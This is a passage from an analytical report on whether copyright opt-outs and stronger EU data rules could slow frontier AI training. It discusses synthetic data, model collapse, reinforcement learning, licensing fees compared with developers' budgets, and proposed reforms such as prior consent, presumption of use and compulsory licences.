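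Training repeatedly on the remaining data cannot teach a model about subjects missing from that data. If the best medical sites have opted out, for example, a model will not learn about drug interactions from repeated training on cookery blogs. Repetition also increases memorisation, which the Munich court treated as copying.

Better filtering gets more out of the pages that remain. The K2-Horizon team scored each page with three programs and graded it by the highest score, so a high score from one program was enough. A developer that loses top-tier pages can also accept lower-scoring ones, and the team's second tier held almost as much text as its first. But filtering adds no text, and opt-outs seem to be more common among the pages that a good filter would keep.

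Code can replace some of the lost data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

### Text written by other models

Four of the six K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the project's training data were synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. The team collected 250 million mathematics problems and used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to write solutions. It also used GPT-OSS to create 259 million programming tasks.

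The main difficulty was getting varied tasks, because a model asked repeatedly for a programming task tends to produce similar ones. The team therefore included a random algorithm, a snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty and style in each request. 73% of the tasks still ended with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase.

The team did not check most of the answers, reasoning that a solution with one wrong step still contains thousands of tokens of sound mathematics. Before its final stage of training, the largest model scored 92.5% on a 2026 mathematics competition, ahead of four roughly comparable open models. It scored 89.5% on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, while the best of the four scored 92.8%. These results are consistent with synthetic text teaching methods better than facts, though the models differ in many other ways.

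The project also found that web text became more useful as models grew, whereas mathematics and instruction data helped small models quickly but their benefit then levelled off. The mixture that worked best at 1.5 billion weights was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion, although only by about two points. Small experiments may therefore make synthetic text look like a better replacement than it would be at the frontier.

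A more familiar worry is model collapse, which The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) explains using a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Suppose one web page in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 10,000 new pages, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. A second model trained only on those pages would then never learn that the disease exists. If each new model is trained on the previous one's output, rare subjects disappear over several generations and the text drifts towards the average.

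Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human text in the mixture. For part of its synthetic data, the K2-Horizon team fetched eight web documents for each question and had GPT-OSS write from them, which brings in facts the model might not produce on its own. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. So synthetic text reduces how much human text developers need, but they probably still need some.

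Human text is also getting harder to find on the web. The AI Downside cites an August 2026 Pew Research Center finding that over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a firm that offers AI companies books printed before 2022 to help them avoid such text.

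### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers for this stage, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own.

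80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* credits this approach with much of the progress after 2024, when many people thought that AI was slowing down. By early 2025, models had gone from hardly being able to multiply two numbers to winning coding competitions.

The method still needs a capable model to start from. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is below 0.01%. If missing text leaves a model with too few successes to learn from on some kinds of problem, it could therefore do more harm than tests before this stage suggest.

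Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can recognise a good answer. A model cannot learn particular facts, such as Kozsó's wish for dolphins, through reasoning alone. Building realistic practice tasks takes experts, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that one company building them for frontier developers cannot find enough people with the right skills. What a model learns from one kind of task transfers only partly to others, so a developer may have to build new tasks for each kind of work.

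### Users' conversations and paid experts

In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating around 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI, or about 36 trillion a year, which is more than DeepSeek's V4 dataset. Most of this text is the model's own writing, so it has the same weaknesses as other synthetic text. The more useful part is what users add, such as a correction to a wrong answer or a sign that the code worked.

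Messages between people are in principle a larger source, but Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use them at scale because of legal problems and because rival companies hold them.

Developers also pay people to produce data the web lacks. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models to train its AI. A finished financial model on a website shows the result but not the steps, so the bankers' work can be better training data than anything a crawler would find. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. This spending buys detailed data on work in valuable professions, but replacing millions of ordinary web pages this way would be very expensive.

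### Do the substitutes avoid the copyright question?

| Substitute | Dependence on scraped text |
|---|---|
| Repetition and filtering | Direct, since the developer copies the pages |
| Synthetic text | Through the model that writes it, and direct if it works from web pages |
| Reinforcement learning | Through the model that does the practising |
| Users' conversations | Through the chatbot, and through any articles that users paste in |
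| Paid expert work | Little in the work itself, but developers use it to improve a model already trained on scraped text |

None of these lets a developer build a general-purpose frontier model without settling whether somebody could lawfully train on scraped text. A developer could avoid that question if a model could learn language the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess. AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. No comparable set of rules can score every sentence in a language.

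But the legal problem may fall on the developer of the model that generated the text. If OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS on an opted-out newspaper, a team using the model's output would not be copying the newspaper unless that output reproduced protected passages. The newspaper's claim over the training copies would be against OpenAI. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep generating text with it, so a new opt-out does not cut off this supply.

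Learning from a stronger model helps developers that are behind more than those at the frontier. A smaller company can do this with or without permission, and Transformer reports that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it illicitly. The company with the strongest model has no better one to learn from, so it relies more on human text, checkable problems and its own models' best attempts.

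### Opt-outs spread while models improved

Blocking of AI crawlers by reliable news sites more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and AI models' capability kept rising quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

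This record shows that opt-outs on the present scale have not stopped progress, but it is little evidence of whether they slowed it, because too much else changed. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers also found ways to improve their models with less computing, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less computing for its initial training on text than its predecessor.

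Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much opted-out text they removed. A developer that kept its old web archives may have lost very little. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of how much this loss matters, since a missing newspaper or medical site would hardly affect a model's ability to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

### Who loses most?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the data advantage of frontier developers "largely illusory", because any team could process the same public text. That was a fair point while most of the web was open, but opt-outs now favour companies that archived the web early. Those companies may also have users whose activity they can learn from and money to pay experts.

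Newcomers can get much of their training data from other developers' datasets and models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a strong focus on Korean that was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from datasets that Nvidia had released. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using stronger open models to write new training text. The K2-Horizon team has published 21.6 terabytes of training data for others to use. A start-up that uses such resources depends on larger organisations continuing to release them, and in Europe it still needs a legal basis for copying any protected text they contain.

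Universities have less money than frontier developers, but in Europe the research exception may let them use pages that a start-up cannot because the owners have opted out. Some universities can also afford synthetic text. At 20 cents per million tokens, generating 10 trillion tokens would cost $2 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer but a lot for most university departments.

Lost data is also harder to replace in languages with little web content. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets. A start-up working in Estonian has much less text online to draw on and could not pay for such a programme itself.

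Open projects have a further disadvantage because rightholders can search their published data for opted-out articles and complain. A closed competitor could keep the kind of pages the Apertus team removed, with little risk of anyone finding out.

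## Would stronger data rules slow developers or only charge them?

Stronger data rules would probably cost frontier developers money without slowing them much. Published text is hard to withhold because anyone who has a copy can make another, and the largest licence fees so far are tiny compared with a frontier developer's annual spending. Most of the reforms under discussion would raise the price of text or make unpaid copying riskier. Requiring permission before training, or ordering developers to withdraw models that infringe copyright, could slow them more, but developers would probably respond to both by paying.

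### Text and chips as points of control

A government that wanted to slow AI could restrict specialised training chips rather than training text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates both inputs on four properties that make something easy to control.

| Property | Chips | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders see who is using it? | High | Low |
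| Excludability: can someone withhold it? | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can someone measure it? | High | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration: do a few suppliers control it? | High | Low |

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre whose heavy power use is hard to hide. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two developers cannot use the same chip at the same time, so a government that blocks a shipment leaves the buyer with fewer chips.

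Text has none of these limits. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as the "copy problem". The 15 trillion tokens of the original FineWeb dataset would fit on three or four large hard drives, which nobody outside the building would notice. Millions of people and companies publish text, so a developer that loses one supplier has many others. The ratings are judgements, but they fit what happened to publishers who asked Common Crawl to delete their articles after developers had downloaded them.

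Exclusive archives are an exception. If a newspaper has scanned its back issues but never put them online, no crawler can reach them and only the newspaper can sell them. The same goes for a hospital's records or a company's internal documents. The owner doesn't need an opt-out, because it can keep the files to itself. Its control weakens once it sells a copy, since it then relies on the buyer to honor the contract.

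Having only a few owners of the data isn't enough by itself to slow developers. Two companies own most of the medical sites that Fan and colleagues studied, but those sites are on the open web and developers may hold years of old copies. The owners have more control over new pages. Medical advice changes, so a developer with only a 2023 copy will eventually want a newer one.

### What developers pay

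An opt-out lets a European publisher sell permission for copying that would otherwise be free. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals, discusses some of the largest in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, and Google has a $100 million arrangement with *The New York Times*. Meta's deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year for three years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Anthropic first paid a news publisher in its deal with the Associated Press, reported in November in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

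These sums overstate the price of training, because most deals also cover retrieval. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes permission to display articles in answers to users' questions, as well as access to current and archived content. Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50%. Training rights still have some value. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) reports that Google has been seeking wider permissions that would let it train on publishers' content.

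Small sites rarely get deals like these, but pay-per-crawl schemes are meant for them. In Cloudflare's version, which it began testing in July 2025, a site sets a price per request, and a crawler that doesn't agree to pay gets an error message. There are few public figures on what such schemes pay out. At a hypothetical cent per page, the beekeeper would earn $3 each time a crawler fetched all 300 of her articles, while a developer fetching ten billion pages would pay $100 million.

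Collective licences divide money according to use. Yahoo became the first licensee of one in November (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Payments under that licence depend on how much an AI product uses an article in its answers and whether it credits the publisher, so they reward retrieval. As far as Kelly knew in September, ProRata, an AI company that promises publishers a share of its revenue, had not yet paid them.

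### Can publishers afford to refuse?

Advocate General Szpunar's Opinion in *Like Company* says publishers are in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do without a deal. The Opinion acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results. The chatbot, meanwhile, can use another publisher's article. Five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, but the Opinion cites none of them.

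Schrepel's objection is convincing for retrieval but applies less well to training, which a publisher can refuse without leaving Google Search. But the refusal also does the developer little harm, since the models that Fan and colleagues trained without news sites did about as well on general tests as models trained with them.

Publishers still get paid, probably because developers want fresh news for retrieval and fewer lawsuits. An opt-out strengthens a publisher's legal position by removing a defence the developer would otherwise have in Europe. This may be worth a lot of money to a publisher even if its articles add almost nothing to the model.

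Publishers would have more bargaining power if they acted together, because a developer refused by one could not turn to another. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper and others have joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing. Common standards fall well short of a joint refusal to license, which could break competition law.

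### Fees beside a developer's budget

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). News Corp's $50 million a year is 0.15% of that total.

Even the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated books looks modest by this standard. It equals roughly twelve days of the company's operating expenses, which were about $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (figures from Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

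Fees could slow training if they were much larger. Suppose OpenAI had signed a hundred deals the size of News Corp's, for a total of $5 billion a year, and had taken all the money from research and development, cutting that budget by 26%. If its training compute had fallen by the same share, and the compute used for frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, OpenAI would have reached any given level of compute about ten weeks late. Fees large enough to halve its compute would have delayed it by about five months.

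These delays are probably overestimates, because a developer can raise more money instead of buying fewer chips. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) shows how much investors have been willing to fund. Fees would matter more if investors became less generous, and they already matter more to start-ups.

### The reforms on the table

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to call for several reforms (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution isn't law, and only the European Commission can propose legislation to carry it out. Later that year, the Commission held a targeted consultation on copyright that also covered deepfakes and pirated broadcasts of live events. India's government has published its own proposal.

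| Reform | Could it stop training? | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Yes, on works whose owners refuse or can't be found | Every owner can ask for a fee |
| Public opt-out register | Only on registered works | Makes a refusal easier to enforce, and so to sell |
| Presumption of use | No | Makes lawsuits easier to win |
| Compulsory licence or levy | No | Sets the fee by law |
| Deletion or withdrawal of models | Yes, for the model concerned | Gives owners a powerful threat |

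A rule requiring prior consent would reverse the default in Article 4, so an owner's silence would count as a refusal. It could take away most of a developer's training text, far more than opt-outs do now, but the developer could still train in a country without such a rule.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks for a workable way to exclude works from training, but would require express consent only for retrieval and other later uses. It also asks the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector. A consent rule for training would probably lead to the same kind of licences, because no developer can negotiate with ten million site owners. Its main effect would then be on the price developers pay for data.

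In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) favour consent but doubt that seeking it only at the training stage achieves much. Once a model has learned from a musician's recordings, its developer can train later models on synthetic music and no longer needs the originals. The researchers propose also checking consent when a user makes a request, so that a singer could allow a parody but refuse an advertisement. This would give artists more control over what models produce, but it would not slow the training of more capable models.

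The Parliament suggested that the EU's intellectual property office, the EUIPO, keep a public register of works excluded from training, in a few standard formats. Joining the register would not cancel earlier opt-outs. It would slow training only if owners registered a large share of the useful text and then refused to sell. Owners who want to be paid have the most reason to register, and they would probably license many of the works they register.

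The beekeeper currently has to prove that a developer copied her articles. The Parliament wants courts to presume that a developer used a protected work if it has not fully met its transparency duties. It would also expand those duties to require an itemised list of every protected work. The developer could rebut the presumption, but would pay her reasonable legal costs if it lost. The French Senate adopted a bill with a similar presumption on 8 April 2026, according to Paint and Painting's *Several unions of publishers and authors pursue Meta and its AI*.

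The presumption would help small owners a great deal, but it would only establish that the developer used the work. If the beekeeper had not opted out, the developer could admit the copying and rely on Article 4. The list could be a bigger problem for developers than the presumption, because much of the text on the web has no known owner. A developer that couldn't complete the list would face the presumption in every case and might delay its European release.

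**A compulsory licence or levy.** In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a blanket licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work. Owners could not refuse, but they would receive royalties set under the law (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). The committee rejected both a free mining exception and ordinary voluntary licensing (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). Developers would pay only after launching a product commercially, according to *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (Free Press Journal, 2025).

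The Indian proposal is the clearest case of a rule that charges developers without being able to stop them. It would not give publishers even the limited power to withhold text that European publishers have through an opt-out. It could raise far more money than private deals do. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so a worldwide levy of 1% would have raised $170 million, more than three times what OpenAI pays News Corp in a year.

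The Parliament opposes letting developers buy a global licence for a flat fee, and insists that owners stay free to refuse and to set their own price. It also asked the Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past use. In its response to the Commission's consultation, Creative Commons suggested a different kind of levy, which would go into a fund for openly available information and give individual authors no right to a payment.

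**Deletion or withdrawal.** The Parliament wants the EU to bar models from its market if their developers did not observe EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. If legislators adopted this, it would settle the argument over Recital 106 in the rightholders' favour. The Parliament did not call for courts to delete models. European courts can already order the destruction of infringing goods under a 2004 directive, but they must consider whether the order is proportionate.

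A developer threatened with having to withdraw its model would probably pay the rights owner instead, as with GEMA's nine songs. A market ban also wouldn't stop the developer from using the model in the United States. Slowing a frontier model everywhere would require similar rules in the countries where developers train models and earn most of their money.

### The case against stronger rules

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, defends the present opt-out. Its best argument is that under a consent rule too many people could each block the use of a dataset, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Such a rule would exclude millions of pages whose owners don't object to training but would never answer a request for permission, and excluding those pages would benefit nobody.

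His economic estimate is much weaker. He calculates that keeping the opt-out, instead of requiring consent, preserves €942 billion of potential extra EU output by 2035. But this assumes that a consent rule "would substantially slow down" AI development, which is the main point in dispute. He also puts the cost of the opt-out itself at €258 billion compared with an unrestricted exception. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which removing opted-out sites barely changed a model's general test scores, though those models were small.

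Biga also argues that compulsory fees would come too early, before AI products are profitable, and could leave creators with nothing to share. This may be true of a start-up, but it is less persuasive for a company with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, even one that made an operating loss. His warning that developers would move abroad is more plausible, but they would keep training models there. Europe would lose the jobs and investment, and frontier models would advance much as before.

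De Champris, writing for a technology industry association's Disruptive Competition Project, argues more narrowly that compulsory opt-out formats would fragment the web, raise compliance costs and weaken European AI. The extra cost of reading one more format is small for a frontier developer, so his argument applies mainly to smaller companies.

Any change to the exceptions would need a full EU legislative process, and member states would then have to write it into national law. Biga objects to the years of uncertainty this would create for developers. The delay is also a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI, though he does not draw that conclusion. The 2019 directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. On the same timetable, a new directive proposed in 2027 would take effect around 2032.
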